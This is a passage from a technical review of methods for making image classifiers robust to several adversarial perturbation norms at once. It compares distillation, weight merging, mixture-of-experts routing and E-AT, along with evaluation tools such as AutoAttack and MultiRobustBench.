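Wang, Mo and colleagues label the last column "Union", but define it as the average of the two accuracies. True union accuracy cannot exceed the lower of the two. For the ResNet-18s, that ceiling is 46.24% for the two-learner Generalist++, 46.08% for MSD and 48.32% for RAMP. Generalist++'s 3.1-point lead over MSD in the average therefore comes almost entirely from l2, and the true union accuracies could be in any order. The evidence for Generalist++ is better on the wide ResNet, where it has the highest ceiling by 3.3 points.

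One of the CIFAR-100 averages is also wrong. For the two-learner ResNet-18, the paper gives accuracies of 24.23% and 38.25% and an average of 33.84%, but the mean of those two accuracies is 31.24%. The correction reduces the model's lead over MSD from 4.9 points to 2.3.

Some baselines look weak. Croce and Hein's method of training on l1 and l∞ attacks scored 55.70% under l2 with a ResNet-18 in this comparison, but 66.4% in their own experiments. The global learner also benefits from weight averaging, which by itself improved AVG and MAX in Xiao and colleagues' experiments. Comparing the global learner with an AVG network that uses the same weight averaging would show how much the separate learners add.

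None of these tests used l1 attacks, although robustness to l∞ attacks transfers much less well to l1 attacks than to l2 attacks. On ImageNet, a merged ResNet-50 beat one trained with ordinary adversarial training by 0.9 points under l∞ attacks and 1.7 under l2. But the l2 radius was only 0.25, and the ordinary adversarially trained network already scored 57.30% under l2 attacks, compared with 64.02% on clean images, so there was little conflict between the two norms.

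### Mixture of Robust Experts: a gate over whole networks

Routing does not need compatible weights if each specialist stays whole. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture of Robust Experts (MoRE)*, gave a separate ResNet-18 the job of gate. For each image it computes one share per expert, and the system returns the weighted sum of the experts' outputs:

f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x)

Because the shares depend on the image, an attacker can exploit them. Suppose that after an l∞ attack on a photograph of a cat, the l∞ expert assigns "cat" a probability of 0.60, the l2 expert 0.50, and an expert trained only on clean images 0.05. With shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the system assigns "cat" a probability of 0.525. If the attacker can also shift the shares to 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, that probability drops to 0.15, even though each expert's output is unchanged.

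Xu and colleagues therefore attack the gate and experts together during training. They update only the gate and the last layer of each expert, and they alternate between attacks. This makes it fairly quick to add an expert for a new perturbation. They tested the system on CIFAR-10 with an l∞ radius of 8/255 and an l2 radius of 1.0, which is twice the usual l2 value.

| Network | Clean | PGD l∞ | PGD l2 |
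|---|---|---|---|
| l∞ specialist | 81.28% | 48.01% | 35.57% |
| l2 specialist | 80.73% | 39.29% | 47.97% |
| MAX | 69.96% | 42.43% | 44.13% |
| AVG | 71.87% | 40.30% | 43.21% |
| MSD | 76.21% | 42.83% | 43.92% |
| Mixture of Robust Experts | 81.75% | 41.95% | 48.75% |

The mixture matches the l2 specialist's accuracy under l2 attacks and has much better clean accuracy than the other combined methods. Under l∞ attacks, though, its accuracy is 6 points below the l∞ specialist's and slightly below that of MAX and MSD. There is no figure for union accuracy, but it could not be above 41.95%.

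A larger mixture also had experts for artificial fog and snow. Its gate does not seem to simply pick the right specialist, since the mixture scored 83.12% on clean images, compared with 95.25% for the clean expert, and 65.21% under fog, compared with 88.44% for the fog specialist. Training the gate against attacks may explain the lower scores. The clean expert scored 0% under PGD, so an attacker could easily exploit a gate that relied on it for every image that looked clean.

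The system is also large. It has nine experts, including the clean expert and one for each of two strengths of l∞, l2, fog and snow. Every prediction requires running all nine plus the gate, which makes ten ResNet-18s, compared with one after distillation or merging.

### Gates that treat every attack alike

Smaller experts reduce this overhead. In *RoME* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026), all the experts share one backbone, and each adds only a low-rank update to the backbone's weights. A hypothetical layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs would have 262,144 weights. A rank-8 update to that layer would be the product of a 512 × 8 matrix and an 8 × 512 matrix, so it would need only 8,192 numbers, or about 3% as many. The backbone can learn the features that help against every attack, leaving the experts to learn what is specific to each attack.

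Kim and colleagues found that the experts in a plain mixture of experts tended to learn the same features instead of specializing, and that the gates learned to route all the perturbation types in nearly the same way.

Identical routing removes the point of having a gate. Suppose a layer has shared weights W, expert i adds an update Uᵢ, and the gate gives it a share wᵢ. For an input h, the layer computes

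Σᵢ wᵢ · (W + Uᵢ)h = (W + Σᵢ wᵢUᵢ)h

If the shares are the same for every image, the expression in brackets on the right is a single fixed set of weights. The mixture then behaves like an ordinary merged network, and the gate adds computation without making the network more flexible.

RoME counters this by using features from both small regions and the whole image to detect the perturbation type, and by training the gate to use different experts for different types. Kim and colleagues report higher union and clean accuracy than earlier methods, and better resistance to perturbations absent from training. But more distinctive routing could also give attackers more to exploit, since an attack that imitates another perturbation type might be sent to an expert that handles it poorly.

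### Robust CurveMoE: experts from a path between specialists

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Robust CurveMoE*, combine weight merging with routing. They start with an l1 specialist, θ₁, and an l∞ specialist, θ∞, and connect them by a curve through the space of possible weights:

φ(t) = (1 − t)² · θ₁ + 2t(1 − t) · ω + t² · θ∞

The curve starts at the l1 specialist (t = 0) and ends at the l∞ specialist (t = 1). At t = 0.5, the network's weights are 25% θ₁, 50% ω and 25% θ∞. For each minibatch, the trainer picks a random t, attacks the network at that point with MSD and adjusts only ω. The curve therefore bends around the poor networks that a straight average of unrelated specialists might produce.

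Networks near each end of the trained curve do best against that end's norm, while l2 accuracy peaks at two points in between. An earlier method, ERMC, deploys a single network from such a curve. Robust CurveMoE uses several:

1. Sample networks along the curve and measure each one's accuracy under l1, l2 and l∞.
2. Keep those whose lowest accuracy is within 2 points of the best such score.
3. From these, choose the best network on clean images and the best under each norm, which gives four experts.
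4. Find the three layers whose gradients respond most strongly to attacks. Keep four versions of each, one per expert, and share all the other layers.
5. Give each of the three layers its own gate, which selects one version per image, and fine-tune the gates and experts with a mixture of clean and MSD losses.

With three gates and four choices at each, an image can take 64 routes through the network. The shared layers come from whichever eligible network on the curve is closest on average to the four experts. Fine-tuning is still necessary because the recombined network is not itself on the curve.

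To save time, Zhang and Wang train only the 30% of ω with the largest gradients at the start. This cut curve training time by 36%, while average clean accuracy along the curve fell only from 57.52% to 56.82%. Training a random 30% instead lowered it to 52.95%. Raising the share from 30% to 50% hardly changed the training time, presumably because crafting the attacks takes up most of it.

They tested a wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, with radii of 12 for l1, 0.5 for l2 and 8/255 for l∞. They also tested a small vision transformer on ImageNet-100, a hundred-class subset of ImageNet, with radii of 75, 2 and 4/255 respectively. They used AutoAttack for all robust scores. Unlike Wang, Mo and colleagues, they report true union accuracy.

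| Dataset | Method | Clean | l1 | l2 | l∞ | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ERMC | 55.65% | 17.42% | 35.90% | 18.32% | 15.86 ± 0.38% |
| CIFAR-100 | MSD | 54.72% | 24.85% | 33.16% | 17.63% | 15.21 ± 0.45% |
| CIFAR-100 | Robust CurveMoE | 58.34% | 28.40% | 36.48% | 19.71% | 18.23 ± 0.67% |
| ImageNet-100 | ERMC | 67.22% | 42.18% | 50.68% | 40.46% | 37.52 ± 0.96% |
| ImageNet-100 | MSD | 69.90% | 62.10% | 49.80% | 38.20% | 35.84 ± 0.26% |
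| ImageNet-100 | Robust CurveMoE | 73.58% | 67.62% | 54.34% | 41.96% | 39.65 ± 0.54% |

Robust CurveMoE leads in every column, and its union accuracy is 2.4 and 2.1 points higher than that of ERMC, the stronger baseline. Splitting five layers instead of three raised union accuracy further, to 19.45% and 42.93%, but required more training resources.

### Attacking the gate as well

Those scores probably overstate the network's robustness. A gate that selects a single expert switches abruptly, so an attacker learns little from the gradient about what another expert would do. Zhang and Wang therefore designed a separate l∞ attack that pushes the gates towards the l1 expert and makes that expert misclassify the image. They ran it on versions with a looser limit in step 2, which allows more specialized experts into the mixture.

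| Dataset | Limit in step 2 | l∞ accuracy, AutoAttack | Accuracy when the attack targets the gates and the l1 expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 2 points | 19.71% | 14.58% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5 points | 21.45% | 9.96% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 points | 22.29% | 9.74% |
| ImageNet-100 | 2 points | 41.96% | 38.18% |
| ImageNet-100 | 5 points | 42.85% | 31.79% |
| ImageNet-100 | 10 points | 47.53% | 15.67% |

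More specialized experts looked better under AutoAttack but did much worse under the targeted attack. In the last row, AutoAttack missed a harmful change for at least 32% of the images. This fits an earlier finding in *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) that the experts in such systems are more vulnerable than the router. A router is most dangerous when it can send an image to an expert that is weak against the attack in use.

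The targeted attack also affects the main result. If it used the standard l∞ radius and the scores are for the whole network, union accuracy is at most 14.58% on CIFAR-100 and 38.18% on ImageNet-100. On CIFAR-100, that is below the reported union accuracy of both baselines. On ImageNet-100, it leaves a lead over ERMC of at most 0.7 points, which is less than the variation in ERMC's score. The baselines have no gate to attack, but other stronger attacks might lower their scores too. Zhang and Wang tested only l∞ attacks aimed at the l1 expert, so l1 attacks aimed at the l∞ expert could reduce union accuracy further.

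### Costs and evidence compared

| Approach | Training cost | Deployed size | Gate | Evidence on union accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation (MAT) | Attacks on the specialists and the generalist | One network | No | Higher than for networks without teachers, but those were trained differently |
| Merging (Generalist++) | Attacks on the specialists only | One network | No | None; the "Union" column is a mean |
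| Routing between whole networks (Mixture of Robust Experts) | All the specialists, then the gate and final layers | Up to ten networks | Yes | None |
| Routing between parts of networks (Robust CurveMoE) | Two specialists, a curve and fine-tuning | One network with four versions of three layers | Yes | Higher than MSD and ERMC under AutoAttack, but the lead shrinks or disappears when the attack targets the gates |

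Distillation restricts the specialists least, since they can have any architecture and starting point, and it leaves no gate to attack. However, the student usually needs adversarial training of its own. Merging keeps more of what the specialists have learned and takes less training, but only if their weights stay close together, which may limit how far they can specialize. Routing allows the most specialization, but Robust CurveMoE's results suggest that too much is unsafe when the attacker can influence the route.

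These studies use different datasets, networks and radii, so their scores don't show which approach is best. To compare the approaches directly, researchers could fine-tune a copy of one robust network for each norm. They could then average the three specialists' weights, place the same specialists behind a gate, or use them as teachers, and run every attack against each complete system.

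## Tests with stronger attacks and unseen perturbations

Liu and colleagues tested their MAT generalists with thirteen attacks, but not with AutoAttack or l1-APGD, an improved l1 attack. These stronger attacks have lowered the scores of similar networks trained without teachers, in one case by more than 20 points. The tests also covered only the three perturbation types used in training, and a real attacker could use others.

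### AutoAttack

An ordinary PGD test depends on the tester's choice of step size and number of steps, and a poor choice makes a network look more robust than it is. AutoAttack removes most of these choices by running four attacks with preset settings. An image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all four.

- APGD is a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with large steps, and when progress stalls it halves the step size and returns to the best perturbation found so far.
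- A second run of APGD replaces cross-entropy with another loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR).
- FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer, rather than the most harmful perturbation of a given size.
- Square Attack changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that raise the loss, so it needs no gradients.

The DLR loss deals with the masked gradients that very large logits can cause. For a correctly classified image, it is

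−(z₁ − z₂) / (z₁ − z₃)

where z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the three highest logits. Logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for truck give −0.67. If every logit were 100 times larger, the DLR loss would still be −0.67, but the cross-entropy gradient would vanish.

Croce and Hein report that the two APGD runs alone accurately measure the robustness of adversarially trained networks, so they used only those two on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, where FAB and Square Attack sometimes find more adversarial examples, they ran all four attacks.

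### How older l1 attacks waste their budget

A perturbed image is valid only if every colour value stays between 0 and 1. Older l1 attacks project the perturbation onto the l1 ball and then clip the colour values to this range, which can leave the perturbation much smaller than the l1 limit allows.

An attack with an l1 limit of 1 might start with increases of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3 to three colour values of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3. These increases total 1.6, so the usual projection subtracts 0.2 from each, leaving 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which uses the whole limit. But the first value can rise by only 0.1 before it reaches 1, so clipping reduces the increases to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, which uses only half the limit.

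l1-APGD, from Croce and Hein's *Mind the box*, projects onto the set of changes that satisfy both limits at once. In this example it would keep increases of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3, for a total of 0.9. An older attack with a nominal limit of 12 may therefore be testing a considerably smaller perturbation. The same waste makes an attack less useful in training.

### Older networks under the new tests

Maini and colleagues released their trained networks, and Croce and Hein retested several of them. The table compares union accuracy in the two tests.

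| Dataset | Network | Original test | New test | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | AVG | 34.9% | 21.1% | 13.8 points |
| MNIST | MAX | 42.1% | 20.3% | 21.8 points |
| MNIST | MSD | 58.4% | 48.7% | 9.7 points |
| CIFAR-10 | MSD | 47.0% | 41.4% | 5.6 points |

On MNIST, the l1 attack changed the results most. The MSD network's accuracy fell from 65.0% to 51.0% under l1 but changed by little more than a percentage point under l∞ and l2. MAX's lead over AVG also disappeared, so the original ranking of those two networks depended on which attacks were used.

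On CIFAR-10, the MSD network lost 6.5 points under l1 and 4.9 under l∞. Part of the l∞ loss may come from a slightly larger radius, since Croce and Hein used 8/255 (0.0314) and Maini and colleagues had trained and tested at 0.03. Croce and Hein retrained the AVG and MAX networks on CIFAR-10 instead of retesting the old ones.

Their comparison does not include the MAT generalists. If MAT-MAX lost the same 5.6 points as the MSD network, its union accuracy would fall from 48.0% to 42.4%, below the retrained MAX network's 44.0%. The actual loss could be smaller or larger.

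### E-AT: training on the two extreme norms

Croce and Hein ran these tests to evaluate their own method, extreme norm adversarial training (E-AT). It uses no teachers and no l2 attacks. For each batch it runs either an l1 or an l∞ attack, so an epoch takes about as long as training against a single perturbation type. E-AT picks the attack at random, with

probability of l1 = e₁ / (e₁ + e∞)

where e₁ and e∞ are running averages of the network's error rates on batches attacked with each norm. Error rates of 90% under l1 and 50% under l∞ would give l1 a probability of 64%. E-AT therefore favours the more damaging attack, as MAX does, but it doesn't have to run both to find out which that is.

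The reason for leaving out l2 is geometric. A guarantee that covered only the l1 and l∞ balls would protect against l2 changes of up to about 0.22. A perturbation outside both balls must change at least one value by more than 8/255 and have a total change above 12. It can reach that total by changing each of the other 3,071 values by about 0.004, which keeps the l2 length small.

The much larger radius for linear classifiers, about 0.62, comes from weighted averages of l1 and l∞ perturbations. If neither of two perturbations changes a linear classifier's answer, no weighted average of them can, because the average's score lies between their scores. These averages include all l2 perturbations up to roughly √(ε₁ · ε∞), where ε₁ and ε∞ are the l1 and l∞ radii.

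To check this rule on deep networks, Croce and Hein trained with pairs of l∞ and l1 radii ranging from 16/255 and 6 to 4/255 and 24, keeping the product constant. All the networks had similar l2 robustness, although the protected l2 radius would have ranged from 0.13 to 0.44 if it depended only on the l∞ and l1 balls.

On MNIST, the rule predicts too little protection for the l2 test. The radii of 0.3 and 10 give an l2 radius of about 1.7, but the test uses 2. E-AT scored 56.4% on this test, compared with 65.7% for SAT, which also runs one attack per batch but draws from all three types.

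The next table shows CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein trained from scratch and tested at radii of 8/255, 0.5 and 12. MNG-AC, the full method of Madaan, Shin and Hwang, combines SAT with learned noise and a penalty for inconsistent predictions.

| Network | Training | Clean | Union | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | SAT | 83.9% | 40.4 ± 0.7% | 161 |
| ResNet-18 | AVG | 84.6% | 40.1 ± 0.8% | 479 |
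| ResNet-18 | MAX | 80.4% | 44.0 ± 0.7% | 466 |
| ResNet-18 | MSD | 81.1% | 43.9 ± 0.8% | 306 |
| ResNet-18 | E-AT | 81.9% | 42.4 ± 0.7% | 160 |
| WRN-28-10 | SAT | 80.5% | 45.7 ± 0.6% | 925 |
| WRN-28-10 | MNG-AC | 81.3% | 43.3 ± 0.7% | 1,500 |
| WRN-28-10 | AVG | 82.5% | 45.1 ± 1.1% | 2,771 |
| WRN-28-10 | MAX | 79.9% | 47.4 ± 0.8% | 2,479 |
| WRN-28-10 | MSD | 80.6% | 46.9 ± 0.1% | 1,554 |
| WRN-28-10 | E-AT | 79.9% | 46.4 ± 0.3% | 921 |

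E-AT comes within 1.6 points of MAX on the smaller network and 1.0 on the larger one, in about a third of the time. MAT requires far more computation. E-AT's ResNet-18 needs 10 attack steps per image for 80 epochs, or 800 in all, while MAT-MAX needs 280 steps for 120 epochs, or 33,600. Much of that difference comes from MAT's longer attacks, but with attacks of equal length MAT-MAX would still run six for every one E-AT runs.

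### Specialists as starting points

E-AT can also begin from a specialist's weights. Three epochs of E-AT raised the union accuracy of an l∞-trained ResNet-18 from 7.7% to 42.2%, about what 80 epochs of E-AT from scratch achieve. Starting from an ordinary network gave only 29.8% union accuracy and 66.6% clean accuracy. So starting from the specialist's weights speeds up training against other norms, and it requires no soft labels. Croce and Hein did not compare this with using the same specialist as a teacher.

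Starting from a specialist mattered more than which specialist it was. Three epochs of E-AT brought l2 and l1 specialists to 39.4% and 40.3%, respectively. Croce and Hein suggest that the l∞ specialist is the best starting point because l∞ is the hardest of the three attacks on CIFAR-10.

Their highest union accuracy was 51.2%, from a very large network (WRN-70-16) that had already been trained on l∞ attacks with extra images. Its l∞ accuracy fell from 65.6% to 54.3% in the process. The 51.2% is not comparable with the 48.0% for MAT-MAX, because MAT-MAX used a ResNet-18 trained without extra data and was tested with weaker attacks.

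On ImageNet, a single epoch raised the union accuracy of a small vision transformer from 2.7% to 26.7%, with radii of 4/255 for l∞, 2 for l2 and 255 for l1. The l1 attack was the hardest of the three.

### RAMP and S2O

RAMP (Jiang and Singh, 2024) also uses no specialist teachers. It keeps one network's logits close together under different attacks, so the output under one attack acts a little like a soft label for another. RAMP's scores in the Generalist++ comparison cover only l∞ and l2, so they don't measure robustness to the union of all three norms.

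*S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) works on a network's weights instead of the attacks. It treats the weights as random variables and derives an upper bound on the network's error on new images under attack. The bound is the error on attacked training images plus a term that depends partly on how strongly the weights are correlated. S2O therefore adds a penalty to the training loss, equal in principle to the sum of the squared entries of the correlation matrix. For two weights with correlation r, this sum is 2 + 2r², or 3.62 when r is 0.9 and 2.02 when r is 0.1. In practice, S2O controls the correlations through how the outputs of a layer's units vary together.

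The penalty doesn't depend on which attack produced the training images, so S2O can supplement other forms of adversarial training, and Jin and colleagues present it partly that way. In principle, a trainer could add it to E-AT or to a distilled generalist. The bound covers l2 perturbations of a single size, so it doesn't guarantee robustness to a union of norms.

### What mutual training did for unseen perturbations

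Liu and colleagues tested one version of MAT on attacks absent from training. This version uses two networks, both trained only on l∞ attacks. The tests used adversarially chosen fog, Gabor noise (a striped texture) and elastic distortion, which warps the image. The table gives the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Clean | Fog | Gabor | Elastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 84.21% | 40.59% | 69.48% | 51.30% |
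| Wang, Zou and colleagues' method | 83.07% | 41.80% | 70.01% | 51.74% |
| MAT, first network | 81.22% | 46.27% | 71.36% | 56.73% |
| MAT, second network | 81.91% | 46.01% | 71.19% | 57.11% |

The first network scored 5.7 points higher than ordinary adversarial training under fog, 1.9 higher under Gabor noise and 5.4 higher under elastic distortion, although its clean accuracy was lower. The gains on CIFAR-100 were larger, at 6.6, 3.9 and 7.9 points.

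The single-network method of Wang, Zou and colleagues, which supplied MAT's classification loss, closed about half of the gap under PGD but only about a fifth under fog and less than a tenth under elastic distortion. This makes it more plausible that learning from a second network helped, though differences in training settings could also have contributed.

These results do not test the version with specialists and a generalist.

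### What training on several norms does for unseen perturbations

Croce and Hein ran a closer test with networks trained on several norms without teachers. They attacked WRN-28-10 networks with eight attacks not used to train any of them. The l0 attack can change up to 18 pixels by any amount, and the JPEG attack changes the image in its compressed form. The table does not show the small-patch, one-pixel-frame and snow attacks separately, but its last two columns cover all eight attacks.

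| Training | l0 | JPEG | Fog | Gabor | Elastic | Average | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l∞ only | 7.3% | 5.1% | 36.0% | 52.5% | 59.4% | 30.5% | 2.0% |
| l1 only | 40.9% | 25.5% | 35.6% | 41.2% | 53.3% | 34.9% | 8.6% |
| AVG | 39.7% | 30.4% | 37.2% | 49.9% | 58.1% | 38.0% | 10.9% |
| MAX | 35.1% | 33.5% | 34.5% | 53.4% | 58.5% | 39.7% | 15.3% |
| MSD | 36.9% | 33.4% | 34.6% | 51.5% | 59.7% | 38.7% | 12.9% |
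| E-AT | 39.5% | 38.7% | 34.8% | 50.2% | 58.6% | 40.4% | 15.9% |

Training on several norms raised union accuracy over the eight unseen attacks from 2.0% for the l∞ specialist to between 10.9% and 15.9%. MAX was 4.4 points ahead of AVG, so its advantage on the union of known norms may extend to other attacks. With 1,000 test images, the 0.6-point difference between MAX and E-AT is too small to show which is better.

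The improvement came mainly from the l0 and JPEG attacks. An l0 attack makes a few large changes, much as l1 attacks often do, which probably explains why the l1 specialist also did well against it. Under fog, Gabor noise and elastic distortion, the networks trained on several norms scored about the same as the l∞ specialist. A network with no adversarial training scored 47.3% under fog, higher than any network in the table.

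Adding more norms to training therefore made little difference against the three attacks that Liu and colleagues chose. A three-norm generalist might still benefit from its peers, as the two-network version seems to have done, but the extra norms would probably not help against these attacks.

### MultiRobustBench

Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) extended this kind of test to many more attacks in *MultiRobustBench*. They tested 16 CIFAR-10 networks against nine attack types at 20 strengths each, for a total of 180 attacks and 2,880 evaluations. Three types use the three norms. Five others change colours, shift pixels, warp the image elastically or alter its JPEG encoding in one of two ways. The last limits changes by LPIPS, an image distance computed by another network, which matches human perception better than the norms do.

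Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so Dai and colleagues compare each score with that of a specialist. For every attack and strength, they trained ResNet-18 networks against exactly that attack and averaged their accuracy over three runs. The competitiveness ratio of a tested network is

100 × (its accuracy under the attack) / (the specialists' accuracy under the attack)

If a network scores 30% where the specialists score 60%, its ratio is 50. A larger network's ratio can exceed 100. One leaderboard ranks networks by their average ratio over all the attacks, and another ranks them by their lowest ratio.

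A WRN-28-10 trained with MNG-AC and extra data had the best average, 67.76. The highest of the 16 networks' lowest ratios was 3.30. Since no specialist can score above 100%, every network was right on at most 3.3% of images under its worst attack, compared with 10% for guessing among ten classes.

This result is partly explained by the severity of the attacks, which go up to 0.1 for l∞, 2.5 for l2 and 30 for l1, all well beyond the radii used in training. Severity is not a complete explanation, because the ratio adjusts for attacks that even a specialist cannot resist. The two attack types that move pixels were the hardest, and no network averaged above 38.48 under elastic distortion or 50.35 under the pixel-shifting attack.

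The 16 networks included ones trained with AVG, MAX and MSD, but no distilled generalist. None of the three ranked in the top seven by average ratio. A network trained only on l2 attacks, with a million synthetic images, came second. Extra data may therefore improve average robustness to unfamiliar attacks more than training on extra norms does, though the leaderboard does not vary the two separately.

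Dai and colleagues also trained their own networks to see which choices matter. Extra data raised the average ratio but usually not the lowest. Longer training raised the average but tended to reduce the lowest. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 generally did better than the larger ResNets, which may have fitted the training attacks too closely. A long schedule or a larger network might therefore improve a distilled generalist's scores on the specialists' own perturbation types while making other attacks more damaging.

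The benchmark's other measure, the stability constant, measures sudden drops in accuracy between attacks of similar difficulty, where difficulty is the specialists' error rate. It is the largest ratio of the change in a network's accuracy to the change in difficulty, so lower is better. MSD had 1,803, MAX 2,145 and AVG 2,502. A 50-point drop in accuracy between two attacks whose difficulty differs by 0.02 points gives 2,500, so small random differences between the specialists can change the constant a great deal.

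### Scores at a single radius

MultiRobustBench varies attack strength, but most studies of distillation test each norm at one radius. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, show how much the choice of radius can affect the results. They use attacks that, like FAB, search for the smallest change to each image that causes a misclassification. The sizes of these changes give robust accuracy at every radius.

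Suppose the smallest harmful change to each of four images has an l2 size of 0.6 for network A. For network B, the sizes are 0.3, 0.4, 1.2 and 1.2. At a radius of 0.5, A resists attacks on all four images and B resists them on two. At a radius of 1, A resists none and B still resists attacks on two images.

Such reversals are common. When Scionis and colleagues moved the l2 radius away from RobustBench's standard value, 17 CIFAR-10 defences shifted at least five places in the AutoAttack ranking. On ImageNet, all ten networks moved at least two places under l∞.

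They also built sets of attacks to make the best use of a fixed number of forward and backward passes through the network. With 4,000 passes per image, their l2 set matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of 13 defences, although AutoAttack used up to 7,566. Their l1 set matched or beat it on eight defences with 4,000 passes and on all 13 with 12,000. These results show that an AutoAttack score, like any other measured robust accuracy, can be too high, but they don't show that its score at the standard radius is wrong, because the comparison covers a range of radii.

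The choice of radius matters even more for union accuracy, which depends on one radius for each norm. At the usual radii, l∞ attacks limit the union accuracy of most CIFAR-10 networks trained on all three norms, so improving l1 robustness barely raises it. A larger l1 radius could make l1 attacks the limiting ones and change which method ranks first. MAT-MAX's l∞ accuracy was 3.8 points higher than MAT-AVG's, but its l1 accuracy was 6.0 points lower, so its 2.1-point lead in union accuracy could reverse at a larger l1 radius.
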